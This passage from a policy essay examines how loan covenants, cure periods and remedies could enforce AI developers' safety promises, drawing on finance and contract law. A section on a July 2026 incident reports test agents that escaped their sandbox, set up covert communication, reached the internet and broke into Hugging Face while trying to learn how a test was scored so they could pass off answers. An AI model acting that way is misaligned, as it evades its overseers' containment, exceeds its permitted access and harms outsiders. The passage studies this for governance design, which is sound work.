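While a breach is only a default, the banks can't yet demand repayment, but they can refuse to lend more. In the hypothetical loan, a refusal would put real pressure on a developer waiting for its second $5 billion, but very little on one that had already drawn it.

### What starts the clock

Suppose a borrower breaks a promise on 1 March. Its finance chief finds out on 20 March, and the agent sends a written notice on 10 April. A thirty-day cure period ends on 31 March if it runs from the breach, on 19 April if it runs from the borrower's knowledge, and on 10 May if it runs from the notice.

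SpaceX had thirty days from written notice to cure most broken promises. A clause that Law Insider's *Non-Performance of Other Covenants and Obligations* traces to 20 contracts is slower still, because the agent gives the notice at the direction of the Required Lenders. Those lenders must find the breach and then agree to act on it, and if they don't, it never becomes an event of default. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a $3.1 billion loan to one of its subsidiaries, starts the thirty days at the notice or when a senior officer learns of the breach, whichever comes first. The second trigger suits promises that lenders can't easily check.

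Cure periods are roughly as long as the repair should take. CoreWeave's subsidiary has three business days to pay late interest and thirty days to fix most other failures. It has sixty days to get a bankruptcy petition against it dismissed, and ninety to replace some of the contracts its project depends on. Some lenders extend the thirty days if the borrower is working hard on a repair that takes longer.

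SpaceX had no time to cure breaches of its negative covenants, and CoreWeave's subsidiary has none for nearly all of its own. A company can easily deliver its accounts late by accident, but it rarely sells a division or pays a dividend unintentionally. Once shareholders have received a dividend, the lenders may not get the money back. A cure period would also let the company try a forbidden deal and see whether anyone objected.

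Lenders also need to settle whether a borrower can end an event of default by fixing the problem late. CoreWeave's lenders can act only "during the continuation" of the event. Under some contracts a late repair ends it, and under others only a waiver does. Suppose a developer released a model past a capability threshold on Monday and withdrew it on Friday. If the withdrawal ended the event of default, it would be over before fifty banks could vote. In a safety loan, an event like this should continue until the lenders waive it.

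### Curing a failed ratio with new money

When a company fails a financial test, its owners can often fix the breach by putting in cash, which lenders call an equity cure. The company in the earlier example had debt of $10 billion and earnings of $2.4 billion, so its ratio of debt to earnings was 4.17, over the limit of 4.0. If the loan lets new money count as earnings, the owners need only $100 million, which raises earnings to $2.5 billion and lowers the ratio to 4.0. If the money has to repay debt instead, they need $400 million.

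The CoreWeave loan allows the cheaper method. The owners have until fifteen days after the accounts are due to put in money, which counts as operating income. In the meantime, the lenders can't demand repayment because of the failed test, but they don't have to lend more. After an initial period without limits, the owners can use this right in at most three of any four consecutive months. That cap is generous, because it lets a company pass even if it would fail three months out of four without its owners' money.

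Cash would be much less useful for curing a failed safety test. It could cover a shortfall in something money buys, such as hours of testing or the minimum staffing that Williams and Freund suggested, but it can't make a model less capable of helping someone build a weapon. The cure for crossing a capability threshold therefore has to be adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

### Waiver, amendment and forbearance

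Lenders often don't want to call in a loan even when they can. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical loan delivers its risk report forty days late, after its cure period has ended. The banks could respond in several ways:

- **Waiver.** They forgive this late report, perhaps for a fee, and the next one is still due on time.
- **Amendment.** They change the contract so that future reports are due later.
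- **Forbearance.** They leave the event of default in place but promise not to act on it until 30 June, provided the developer hires more testers. If it doesn't, they can demand repayment straight away.
- **Reservation of rights.** They write to say that they haven't decided, and that their silence doesn't forgive anything. Without such a letter, the developer might later argue that they had accepted the breach by carrying on as normal.

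A careful waiver reserves rights too. The one that SpaceX got for its three breaches kept all its other obligations in force.

Lenders can also use an amendment to expose hidden problems. The *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement*, a contract in Law Insider's database, needed the signatures of the borrower's group, the Required Lenders and the agent, and could take effect only if no default existed. A borrower facing that condition has to deal with its old breaches before it gets new terms.

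A majority of lenders can usually waive a breach for everyone, so lenders have to watch who votes. CoreWeave's affiliates may buy up to 30% of the subsidiary's loan, but their share doesn't count in votes, which stops the borrower from waiving its own breaches. If they held the full 30%, lenders with just over 35% of the whole loan would form a simple majority. The rule would not exclude a bank that owned a small stake in an AI developer, or a cloud company that had lent to one of its largest customers, since neither controls the borrower. A safety loan could bar lenders like these from voting on safety breaches.

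The earlier draft required every bank to agree before the developer could loosen a capability threshold. If a bare majority could waive breaches, the developer could avoid that requirement by getting a waiver for each release that exceeds the threshold. These waivers should therefore need the same unanimous vote as a change to the threshold.

### What a cure period is for, and what it costs

With a cure period, neither side has to treat a trivial breach as an emergency. If a borrower's accounts arrive two days late, for example, fifty banks don't have to hold a vote. Cure periods also make it safer for the borrower to report a breach, because it still has time to fix it.

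That second benefit depends on what starts the cure period. If it starts when the lenders give notice, a borrower that keeps quiet about a default gets more time than one that reports it promptly. SpaceX's lenders countered this by having the company separately promise to report defaults, with no cure period for breaking that promise. If the period starts when an officer learns of the default, staff may avoid telling the officer.

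The drawback of a cure period is that it lets a party breach without penalty until the period ends. Suppose a developer's required tests take three weeks and a new model earns $20 million a week. With a thirty-day cure period, the developer could release the model first, test it afterwards, and earn $60 million that it would have lost by testing first. It would never commit an event of default, and it could do the same with its next model. Lenders don't worry much about this with late accounts, because a borrower earns nothing by delivering them late.

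The simplest way to remove the $60 million is to make the developer stop the profitable activity during the cure period. Limiting how often the developer can use the cure period would also help. So would denying a cure for deliberate breaches, although the banks would then have to prove that the breach was deliberate.

### A cure schedule for the hypothetical loan

| Breach | Curable? | Clock | What must stop meanwhile |
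| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late safety report or certificate | Yes, twice a year | Ten business days from the due date | New borrowing only |
| Missed evaluation | Yes, once a year | Fourteen days from the due date or the release | Use of any version that the developer has never tested |
| Lapsed security control | Yes, unless an intruder has used the gap | 72 hours from discovery for a temporary fix, thirty days for a permanent one | Copying or moving the affected weights |
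| Model that turns out after release to be past a threshold | Yes, with safeguards or withdrawal | Five days from discovery | New sign-ups, and answers in the dangerous field |
| Release of a model that the developer's own tests put past a threshold, without the safeguards | No | None | The release |
| Stolen weights | No | None, if the developer had broken a security or reporting promise | Copying or moving the weights of any covered model |

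New borrowing stops in every case. The time periods start without notice from the banks, since the banks would usually be the last to know. "Discovery" means the day anyone in the developer's security, evaluation or incident response teams has the facts, even if they have not told an executive.

The developer can't cure a theft of weights, because the thief keeps the copy. But if every theft put the loan in default, the developer would have a strong reason not to look for one. The schedule therefore makes theft an event of default only if the developer failed to guard the weights as promised or failed to report the theft within a day. A developer that guarded the weights and reported the theft on time would still have to list it before borrowing again.

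Five days may be too short to build good safeguards for a model that turns out to be past a threshold. The developer can always withdraw the model and restore it later. That would be costly if many businesses relied on it, and the banks would probably receive requests for more time.

### The seven-day Deep Think gap

The dispute over Google's Deep Think is a useful test because the episode lasted only a week. Gallagher inferred that subscribers used Gemini 3.1 Pro during that week, before its safety documentation came out. The programmer Simon Willison likewise thought the Deep Think upgrade was the public's first exposure to the 3.1 family.

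Suppose Google had promised lenders that it would evaluate every covered model before release, and had thirty days to cure a breach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) would have cured the breach seven days after the upgrade, assuming the evaluation behind it satisfied the promise. That would have prevented an event of default even if the cure period had started on the day of the upgrade. If the period started only when the lenders gave notice, it might never have started.

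A thirty-day cure period would also have allowed longer delays, because it would have turned a promise to report before release into a promise to report within a month. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, dates the first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 April 2025, about three weeks after the model became available to the public. Earlier that year, OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, 22 days after releasing the tool.

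The draft schedule is stricter. Google and OpenAI each said they had tested those 2025 models before release, so only the reports were late. Three weeks is longer than the ten business days allowed for a late report, so both delays would have become events of default. Deep Think would still not have caused an event of default, because seven days is within the fourteen allowed for a missed evaluation. But Google would have had to give subscribers the previous version until it finished the evaluation, which would have been fairly easy because that version already worked.

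A one-week cure period seems about right for a model that turned out to be safe enough to release. It would be much too lenient for a dangerous model, because a week is plenty of time for someone to misuse it. A developer that hasn't tested its model can't know which kind it has, so the duty to stop matters more than the length of the cure period.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and the test environment was supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they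 broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says METR and the research group Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass those answers off as genuine. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

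None of the six covenants drafted earlier squarely covers the attack. A limit on releases wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that led it. The draft does forbid internal use of a model past a threshold without the listed safeguards. But the attack happened during testing, and a developer would have negotiated an exception for testing because it can't measure a model's full ability with every safeguard on.

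The loan therefore needs a seventh covenant requiring the developer to keep models under test away from outside systems. The exception for testing should apply only while the developer complies with that covenant.

**When OpenAI knew.** OpenAI gives enough dates in its technical report to run a thirty-day clock from several starting points:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI had learned | End of thirty days |
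| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. | About 25 June |
| 27 June | Responders had traced suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test, and advised that it need not stop. | 27 July |
| 5 July | Responders had found that someone or something had taken control of an internal system used in the tests. | 4 August |
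| 20 July | OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. | 19 August |

Only the May cure period would have expired before the attack. It would have started only if one research team's knowledge counted as the company's. That knowledge probably wouldn't have counted under a definition like CoreWeave's, which includes only what senior officers know. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

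If the cure period had started in June, OpenAI would have been inside it throughout the attack. On 25 July, two days before the deadline, OpenAI stopped all work with the model that led the attack, and it might have certified in good faith that it had cured the breach. The certificate could have been wrong, since on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident also depends on the date of discovery. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack, and it told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after. OpenAI would therefore have met the deadline if discovery meant the 19 July alert. If the events of 5 July already counted as a serious incident, the report was more than a week late.

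A duty to stop would have mattered more than any of these time limits. On 27 June, responders had to judge whether the activity was serious enough to halt the test. A containment covenant with a duty to stop would have required them to halt it. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, but it resumed testing on 7 July after fixing the weaknesses it had found, and the agents reached the internet again on 8 July. The covenant should therefore also require the outside evaluator to approve the restart. The evaluator might have missed the remaining weakness too, but it would have had less reason to hurry than OpenAI.

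Security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and if each one halted an important test, staff might become slower to log them. The duty to stop could apply only when someone confirms that a model has left its permitted environment, which would probably have covered the internet access in May.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked down the model's weights, rebuilt the systems its agents had compromised, delayed its most advanced training runs and expanded its monitoring. These steps make a repeat less likely, but they don't undo the intrusion or take back the data the agents saw. When a borrower cures a missed interest payment by paying three days late, the lender ends up with its money. Here the injured party was Hugging Face, which would have had no say in whether OpenAI's lenders treated the breach as cured. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

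The contract should treat an attack on outsiders as incurable. The lenders still wouldn't have to call in the loan. They could grant a forbearance until the evaluator had approved the repairs, then waive the default on conditions such as compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI's repairs would count in its favour, but the lenders would decide whether they were enough.

### Cure periods in state law

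Some American states write cure periods into their laws. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general must give a company written notice and wait sixty days before suing. The law bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company avoids the lawsuit if, within the sixty days, it fixes the violation, documents the fix, and changes its internal policies to prevent further violations. The last condition goes further than an ordinary loan, where a borrower that delivers overdue accounts needn't explain how it will avoid being late again.

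In other ways Texas is more lenient. Its penalties are $80,000 to $200,000 for violations that a court finds uncurable, but the attorney general has to wait sixty days even for those. A violation that a company could have cured but didn't costs only $10,000 to $12,000, and a continuing one costs at most $40,000 a day. The attorney general also can't collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which would exclude an internal model like the one that led the July attack.

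Shook, Hardy & Bacon's law firm summary, *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, notes that the bill's right to cure doesn't expire. Colorado's privacy law guaranteed companies a cure period only until 2025, which gave them time to learn the rules without excusing them indefinitely. California's Senate Bill 53, the law closest to the safety promises in the hypothetical loan, gives developers no general right to cure before the state sues.

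Texas law is much more generous than lenders are to companies that find their own violations. A company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through feedback from someone else or through testing, including adversarial testing. Read literally, this defence doesn't require the company to fix the violation. A safety loan could adopt a weaker version by giving the developer twice as long to cure a breach that its own testers discover, if it reports the breach at once and stops the activity in the meantime.

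## Acceleration and other remedies

Once a breach becomes an event of default, the lenders have several remedies. Most make money scarcer or more expensive for the borrower, so their force depends on how badly the borrower needs money.

### From refusing money to seizing assets

The mildest remedy, **refusing new drawings**, has no force once the borrower has drawn everything. Under the *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement*, SpaceX had ten days from signing to draw its $20 billion, and after that its banks had nothing to withhold. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) describes an August loan that CoreWeave could draw until December, paying 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount. A safety loan could spread the drawings over several years on similar terms. At the same fee, keeping $5 billion undrawn would cost the developer $25 million a year.

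Lenders can also charge **default interest**, which for SpaceX was two percentage points above the normal rate. It applied automatically to any principal that SpaceX failed to repay, but for most other events of default the Required Lenders had to ask for it. On the full $20 billion, it would have been $400 million a year. On the hypothetical $10 billion loan, a month of default interest would cost about $17 million, less than the untested model in the earlier example earned in a week.

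Acceleration makes the whole loan due at once. If the borrower can't pay, its lenders can sue, and those with collateral can seize and sell it. The collateral for an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan was computing hardware and a customer contract, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal. Lenders could sell chips without much danger. But a developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, and lenders that seized those would want to sell them to the highest bidder. A safety loan should exclude the weights from the collateral, or let lenders sell them only to a buyer that makes the same safety commitments.

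Lenders keep what they recover. Under SpaceX's contract, the money would have gone first to fees and expenses, then to interest and principal, with any remainder going to SpaceX. Outsiders harmed by a breach would have received nothing.

### How one default spreads

A cross-default clause makes a default under one debt a default under another. SpaceX's clause applied as soon as the holders of another large debt had the right to demand early repayment, even if they hadn't used it. The clause generally excluded certain loans for data centres, AI chips and spaceports whose lenders could claim only those assets. A weaker version, called cross-acceleration, applies only once the other lenders have demanded early repayment.

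The case of the telecoms company Windstream shows how much damage this can do. In 2015 Windstream spun off its fibre-optic and cable network and leased it back. Two years later the hedge fund Aurelius, which had bought Windstream bonds along with credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a company defaults), declared that the deal had broken a covenant. Windstream then sought other bondholders' consent to get rid of the claim, as Schiller and Berro (2019) describe in *Court Rejects Windstream’s Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million*. In *US Bank v. Windstream* (2019), the Southern District of New York found that Windstream had breached the covenant and that its later manoeuvres had neither waived nor cured the breach.

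The ruling awarded $310.5 million against Windstream and also put the company in default on other debts. Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later, according to Debevoise's *Indenture Breach Ruling leads to Windstream Bankruptcy* (2019). JD Supra's *The Net Short* notes that Windstream had no operational failures at the time but suddenly couldn't get money to run its business.

Cross-default clauses could give a fairly small safety loan a lot of force. If the developer had $40 billion of other debt with these clauses, an event of default under the $10 billion loan would put $50 billion at risk. The developer would probably ask its other lenders to exclude safety breaches from their clauses. They might well agree, since they lent the money to earn interest and a safety breach needn't threaten repayment.

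### Why lenders prefer to threaten

Suppose a company owes $10 billion, and is worth $12 billion as a working business but only $6 billion broken up. If the lenders accelerate the loan and force a sale of the company's parts, they recover 60 cents on the dollar and the owners lose everything. If they wait, they may get all their money back. The owners want to protect their $2 billion, so they will usually agree to pay a fee or a higher interest rate, or to accept tighter limits, in return for more time.

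Aurelius used its threat in a similar way. BloombergQuint reported that, before the bankruptcy, Aurelius said Windstream could have avoided its predicament by settling earlier. But an enforcer that also holds credit default swaps has less reason to settle, because it may profit from the default.

Lenders also loosen terms when a borrower falls behind schedule. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) reports that on December 31, 2025, lenders cut the minimum cash required under a CoreWeave loan to $100 million for some months of 2026. They also postponed the first test of whether income covered the debt payments. Demanding early repayment would have made little sense if the main problem was late deliveries.

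In a safety loan, the banks could use the threat of acceleration to make a developer withdraw a model or pay for more testing. The threat would be much weaker if the developer could easily repay the loan.

### What early repayment costs a developer

Acceleration takes back money that the borrower already owed. If the borrower is solvent, its real loss is the cost of replacing the loan.

Suppose a developer has borrowed $15 billion, the size of the credit line Anthropic was arranging before its share sale, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. If its banks demand repayment and it borrows the same amount elsewhere at two percentage points more, it pays an extra $300 million a year in interest. By June 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026).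 A developer with that revenue would take in $300 million in less than three days.

Two points is an assumption, and a weaker borrower would pay more. xAI's floating-rate debt from 2025 cost seven points over the benchmark rate, according to The Next Web. The bridge loan that replaced it had a margin of 0.75 to 1.75 points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. CoreWeave's margin in August was 5.5 points. These loans differ in length and security, but moving from the top of SpaceX's range to CoreWeave's margin would add about $560 million a year in interest on $15 billion.

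A developer that is short of cash may not be able to refinance at all, so the cost of refinancing hardly matters to it. If it has $2 billion in the bank and no willing lender, it can't repay a $15 billion loan and will agree to almost anything its banks ask. A developer with over $100 billion can repay the loan. If the loan costs 6% and its cash earns 4%, repaying early saves it $300 million a year, although it leaves less cash for emergencies. Developers do raise such sums, as OpenAI did with $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic with $65 billion in May, though both have enormous bills for computing power.

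A strong borrower can also escape its promises by repaying early. SpaceX could repay its bridge loan at any time without penalty. It planned to do so less than four months after signing, with money from bonds paying between 5.35% and 6.65% (SpaceX, 2026). A developer could likewise repay its banks and release a forbidden model the next day without breaking any promise.

Acceleration has the same result, because banks that have been repaid normally lose their right to inspect the developer and their say over its safety framework. The safety promises should therefore last the full five years, even if the loan ends sooner.

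### How large the loss has to be

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

*probability of detection × probability of enforcement × loss > gain from the breach*

To take invented numbers, suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model without the required safeguards. If there is a 50% chance that anyone detects the breach and a 60% chance that the banks then act, the developer has a 30% chance of suffering the loss. To deter the developer, the loss must therefore be more than $2 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $6.7 billion.

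Early repayment would cost the developer far less than that. If the $15 billion loan had four years left, the extra interest would total $1.2 billion, and a 30% chance of paying it would cost the developer $360 million on average. The loan would have to be about $83 billion for the extra interest to reach $6.7 billion.

Better detection and enforcement would reduce the loss needed to deter a breach. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance of detection to 90% and automatic remedies did the same for enforcement, a loss of about $2.5 billion would be enough. A harsher remedy can backfire because people hesitate to use it. If the loss rose to $10 billion but the banks became only 30% likely to impose it, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion and the breach would be profitable.

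The gain is probably the hardest number to estimate. Suppose managers thought that releasing first would add 1% to the value of a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in its May funding round. They would expect to gain almost $10 billion, and deterring them would take a loss of more than $30 billion. The loss needed would be smaller if they also feared for the company's reputation or sincerely wanted to keep the promise.

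### The rule against penalties

The contract could set a fixed payment of $7 billion for breach, but English and American courts would refuse to enforce it if they considered it a penalty.

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Under its test, a clause that applies on breach is unenforceable if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. In that case, the injured party can claim only ordinary damages for its actual loss. American courts apply variants of the rule, generally asking whether the agreed sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss.

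Banks would struggle to justify $7 billion under either version. If a developer released a dangerous model and kept paying interest, the banks might have lost nothing, and harm to the public isn't their loss. English law is somewhat more favorable to them, because a legitimate interest can go beyond compensation. A government or a charity set up to protect the public would have a better argument than a bank.

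The English case shows how much the rule can allow. Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold a large stake in their advertising group for up to $147.5 million, payable in stages, and promised not to compete with it. When Makdessi broke that promise, the contract cut off his later instalments, worth up to $44.2 million, and required him to sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill. The company had settled its own claim against him for only $500,000.

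The court upheld both clauses. The buyer had paid partly for Makdessi's loyalty and had a legitimate interest in paying less once it lost that loyalty. The main judgment treated the instalments as money he had to earn by keeping his promises, so losing them wasn't a penalty. It also presumed that well-advised parties of similar strength are the best judges of such terms. That presumption would favour upholding similar terms in a contract between a large developer and its banks.

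A safety contract could pay the developer for compliance, but courts look at the substance of a clause, so calling a fine a bonus wouldn't be enough to avoid the rule against penalties. Courts more readily accept the ordinary remedies in a loan. An English court allowed higher interest after default because a borrower in default is a greater credit risk. Acceleration usually avoids the rule because the borrower repays only what it borrowed.

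### Remedies that don't depend on a debt

The developer could instead put $7 billion in **escrow**, where an independent agent holds the money and either returns it after five years or pays it out if the developer breaks a listed promise. Nobody would have to collect the money from the developer. If the deposit earned 4% a year and the developer could have earned 10% by investing it, escrow would cost the developer $420 million a year even if it kept every promise.

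An arbitrator should decide whether a breach has occurred. The forfeited money should go to people harmed by the breach or to outside safety testing, because banks would have a reason to find breaches if they received it. The penalty rule could still apply. The UK Supreme Court cited a Jamaican land sale in which the seller couldn't keep a 25% deposit, because the customary deposit was 10% and the seller had shown no special reason for more. A surety bond would tie up less of the developer's cash. An insurer would pay after a breach and then recover the money from the developer, but it might dispute the claim first.

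AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI **catastrophe bonds**. Investors place money in a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors every year, and they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that for uncertainty, so the developer pays 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. It estimates that five developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the same rates, $6.7 billion of cover would cost $670 million to $940 million a year.

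AI Frontiers suggests that the bond's terms could move the money into escrow after a measurable technical failure, until a court confirms who is liable. The bond could get money to victims, which acceleration doesn't do, but it would be a poor way to punish the developer because the investors bear the loss. A developer could also become more careless once it had cover. AI Frontiers proposes a surcharge for developers that score badly on an independent safety index, which would help if the index were accurate. The bonds would still pay out after a disaster rather than a broken promise, so a reckless release that happened to do no harm might cost the developer nothing.

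**Interest that steps up after a breach** would be easy to add, since SpaceX's interest margin already changed with its credit rating. In a safety loan, the evaluator's formal opinion could trigger the increase. But each extra percentage point on $10 billion costs only $100 million a year, and the developer might treat that as a fee for breaking its promises. The banks would also earn more from each breach, unless the extra interest went to someone else.

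**Suspending computing power** can stop the developer from profiting from the breach. However, the company supplying the computers would control the suspension, and it may have its own interests. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic pays its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, and has agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, one of its investors. xAI could be too eager to cut off a competitor, though it would lose the rent. Amazon would lose revenue and damage its own investment. An arbitrator should therefore make the decision, and every supplier should agree in advance to follow it.

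A complete shutdown would also cut off the developer's customers and interrupt its safety research. Suspending only new training would do less harm, but the supplier would need to know what its computers were running. A lender could cause a suspension by accident. In July 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion secured loan to speed up its services for OpenAI. If CoreWeave defaulted and its lenders seized the equipment, OpenAI could lose computing power without breaking any promise.

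The contract could instead make the developer's owners or executives **forfeit shares**. Unlike the amount of a loan, the value of the shares would rise as the company grows. At Anthropic's May valuation, about 0.7% of the company was worth $6.7 billion. A trustee could hold the shares from the start and give them up if an arbitrator found a serious breach. Taking executives' shares would put the loss on the people who decide whether to release a model, though it would also give them a reason to hide a breach. An accident could make the shares worth much less just when victims needed compensation. The English penalty rule can also apply to a forced transfer of assets.

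A **court order** to stop the release doesn't require anyone to put a price on the breach. English courts normally order a party to perform its contract only when damages would be inadequate, which should be easier to show for a dangerous model than for late accounts. A bank might find this awkward to argue, since its interest is mostly financial. The judge would control the remedy and could punish a developer that disobeyed. But experts might disagree about the danger, and a full trial can be very slow. Aurelius declared Windstream's default in 2017 but didn't win in court until 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but no order can recall weights the developer has already published.

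### When the remedy is worse than the breach

Windstream's bankruptcy is a warning for anyone designing remedies for AI developers. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its models, and its safety staff might leave. The evaluator could lose access just as control of the weights changed hands. Customers would move to rivals, possibly ones with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument against pausing unilaterally, and it also applies to a forced pause.

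The best reply is to use graduated remedies, which first stop the dangerous activity and threaten the company's survival only if it refuses to comply. The hypothetical loan could use these:

| When it applies | Remedy | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any default | No new drawings | Automatic |
| A default that outlasts its cure period | Two points of extra interest, paid into a fund for outside testing | Automatic |
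| A model in use without its required safeguards | Withdrawal of that model, by court order if necessary | Evaluator, then a judge |
| Refusal to withdraw it, or a second serious breach | Loss of money in escrow | Arbitrator |
| Continued refusal | Suspension of computing power for new training | Arbitrator |
| Failure of the other remedies, or missed loan payments | Acceleration | Banks' vote |

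After a serious breach, the evaluator can skip the milder remedies. If a developer knowingly releases a model past a threshold, the evaluator should demand its withdrawal that day, without waiting to see whether extra interest works. Each later step also needs a short deadline, or the developer could keep earning from the model while disputing the next step.

Acceleration should be the last remedy because it could ruin a financially weak developer but would have little effect on a rich one. In case the developer goes bankrupt, the contract should also require secure storage of the model weights and limit who can buy them, although a bankruptcy court might not enforce those terms.

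Graduated remedies reduce the risk of bankrupting a developer more than they reduce the risk of helping a careless rival. A developer that loses its escrow money can keep competing, but one that must withdraw its best model will lose customers even if it stays solvent. Limiting the withdrawal order to one model and lifting it as soon as the safeguards are ready would reduce that loss, but some customers would still go to developers that had never signed such a contract.

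## Whether covenants change what borrowers do

Lenders hardly ever demand early repayment over a broken covenant. If covenants affect what borrowers do, they must do so mostly through the bargaining after a breach or through borrowers' efforts to avoid one. American public companies have to disclose covenant violations and file their important loan agreements, so economists have thousands of cases to study.

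### Companies just above and just below the limit

Companies invest less after they break a covenant, but that doesn't show that the covenant was the cause. A company usually breaks a covenant because business is bad, and bad business is a reason to cut investment anyway.

*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) uses regression discontinuity to separate the effect of breaching a covenant from the effect of the company's financial condition. Suppose a loan requires a net worth of at least $1 billion. A company worth $1.05 billion and one worth $0.95 billion are in much the same condition, but only the second one's lenders can demand repayment. If investment drops abruptly at the limit, the lenders' new power is the likely reason, because a company's prospects don't normally change suddenly at a number in a contract.

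Chava and Roberts studied loans from 1994 to 2005 that set a minimum for either net worth or the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). Accountants measure both in a standard way, whereas the definitions of "debt" and "earnings" vary from loan to loan. About a third of the companies broke their limit at some point. Their quarterly capital spending then fell by 13%, or about 1% of their capital. The estimate hardly changed when Chava and Roberts looked only at companies within 20% of the limit.

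Managers who manipulate their accounts to stay above the limit could bias this comparison, but controlling for signs of unusual accounting made little difference. Chava and Roberts also cite a survey suggesting that managers are more likely to avoid a violation by cutting investment than by manipulating their reports. So covenants probably reduce investment at some companies that never break them, and the estimate omits that effect.

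The average hides large differences between borrowers:

| Borrower or loan | Fall in quarterly investment, as a share of capital | Comparison group | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lender | 2.3% | More than five lenders | 0.3% fall |
| No earlier loans from this lender | 1.7% | At least three earlier loans | 0.2% rise |
| Large cash holdings | 2.1% | Small cash holdings | 0.2% fall |
| No credit rating | 1.3% | Has a credit rating | 0.5% fall |

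None of the changes in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Chava and Roberts suggest that companies with many lenders already behave better, which leaves less to correct. Another possible explanation is that large groups of lenders struggle to agree on what to demand. If that is right, the fifty banks in the earlier examples would get much less from a developer than a single promisee could.

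The borrowers were also mostly small, with a median loan of $20 million to $25 million. A lender can put much more pressure on a company of that size than it could on a leading AI developer.

### What lenders ask for after a breach

Smith and Warner found few direct limits on investment in bond contracts, but such limits are more common in bank loans. *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2006) examined 3,720 loan agreements between banks and public companies and found that 32% capped the borrower's capital spending. A covenant violation made a cap 14 percentage points more likely.

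Borrowers mostly kept to these caps. In 483 agreements where the researchers could find the amount, nearly 30% of companies spent just under the cap (within 1% of their assets), while about 10% spent just over it. When lenders introduced a new cap, almost half of the observations from before the agreement were above it, compared with less than 10% afterwards. In the published version, Nini and colleagues concluded that the caps reduced investment and that the companies' market value and operating performance then improved. These caps are a better precedent for a safety covenant than anything in the bond market, because the lender directly limits what the company does. However, spending is easier to check than safeguards.

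Lenders' demands can go well beyond the covenant the borrower broke. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) gives the example of Digital Generation Systems, which exceeded its leverage limit in September 2005. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and raised its interest margin by one percentage point. They also halved its permitted capital spending and began checking that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company's cash flows were very strong the following year.

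Among American public companies from 1996 to 2008, the chance that a board forced out its chief executive rose from around 1.5% in the quarters before a covenant violation to roughly 4% in the quarter after. Companies also hired more turnaround specialists. Their assets had grown by 10% in the year before the violation and shrank by 6% in the year after.

Operating cash flow recovered, and the companies' shares beat comparable investments by about 5% a year. Struggling companies often recover anyway, but the researchers tested for this and concluded that it couldn't explain the rebound. Lenders' role in removing executives is harder to establish, because they give such advice privately and the study infers it largely from the timing.

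Later studies examined changes within the companies. Ersahin, Irani and Le, in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation Within Firms*, used Census Bureau data to trace which sites companies closed after a violation and where they moved the resources. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a violation, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors. A safety promisee might value having a director with links to it more than receiving a fee, since a director can question a release before it happens.

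Mariano and Tribo argue that lenders' influence can either reduce or increase a company's investment, because lenders sometimes do better by supporting managers than by punishing them.

### A trigger for renegotiation

These results fit a theory that the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1992. An investor and a founder can't agree in advance what to do in every situation their business might face, but they can agree that a signal they both can observe will determine who decides.

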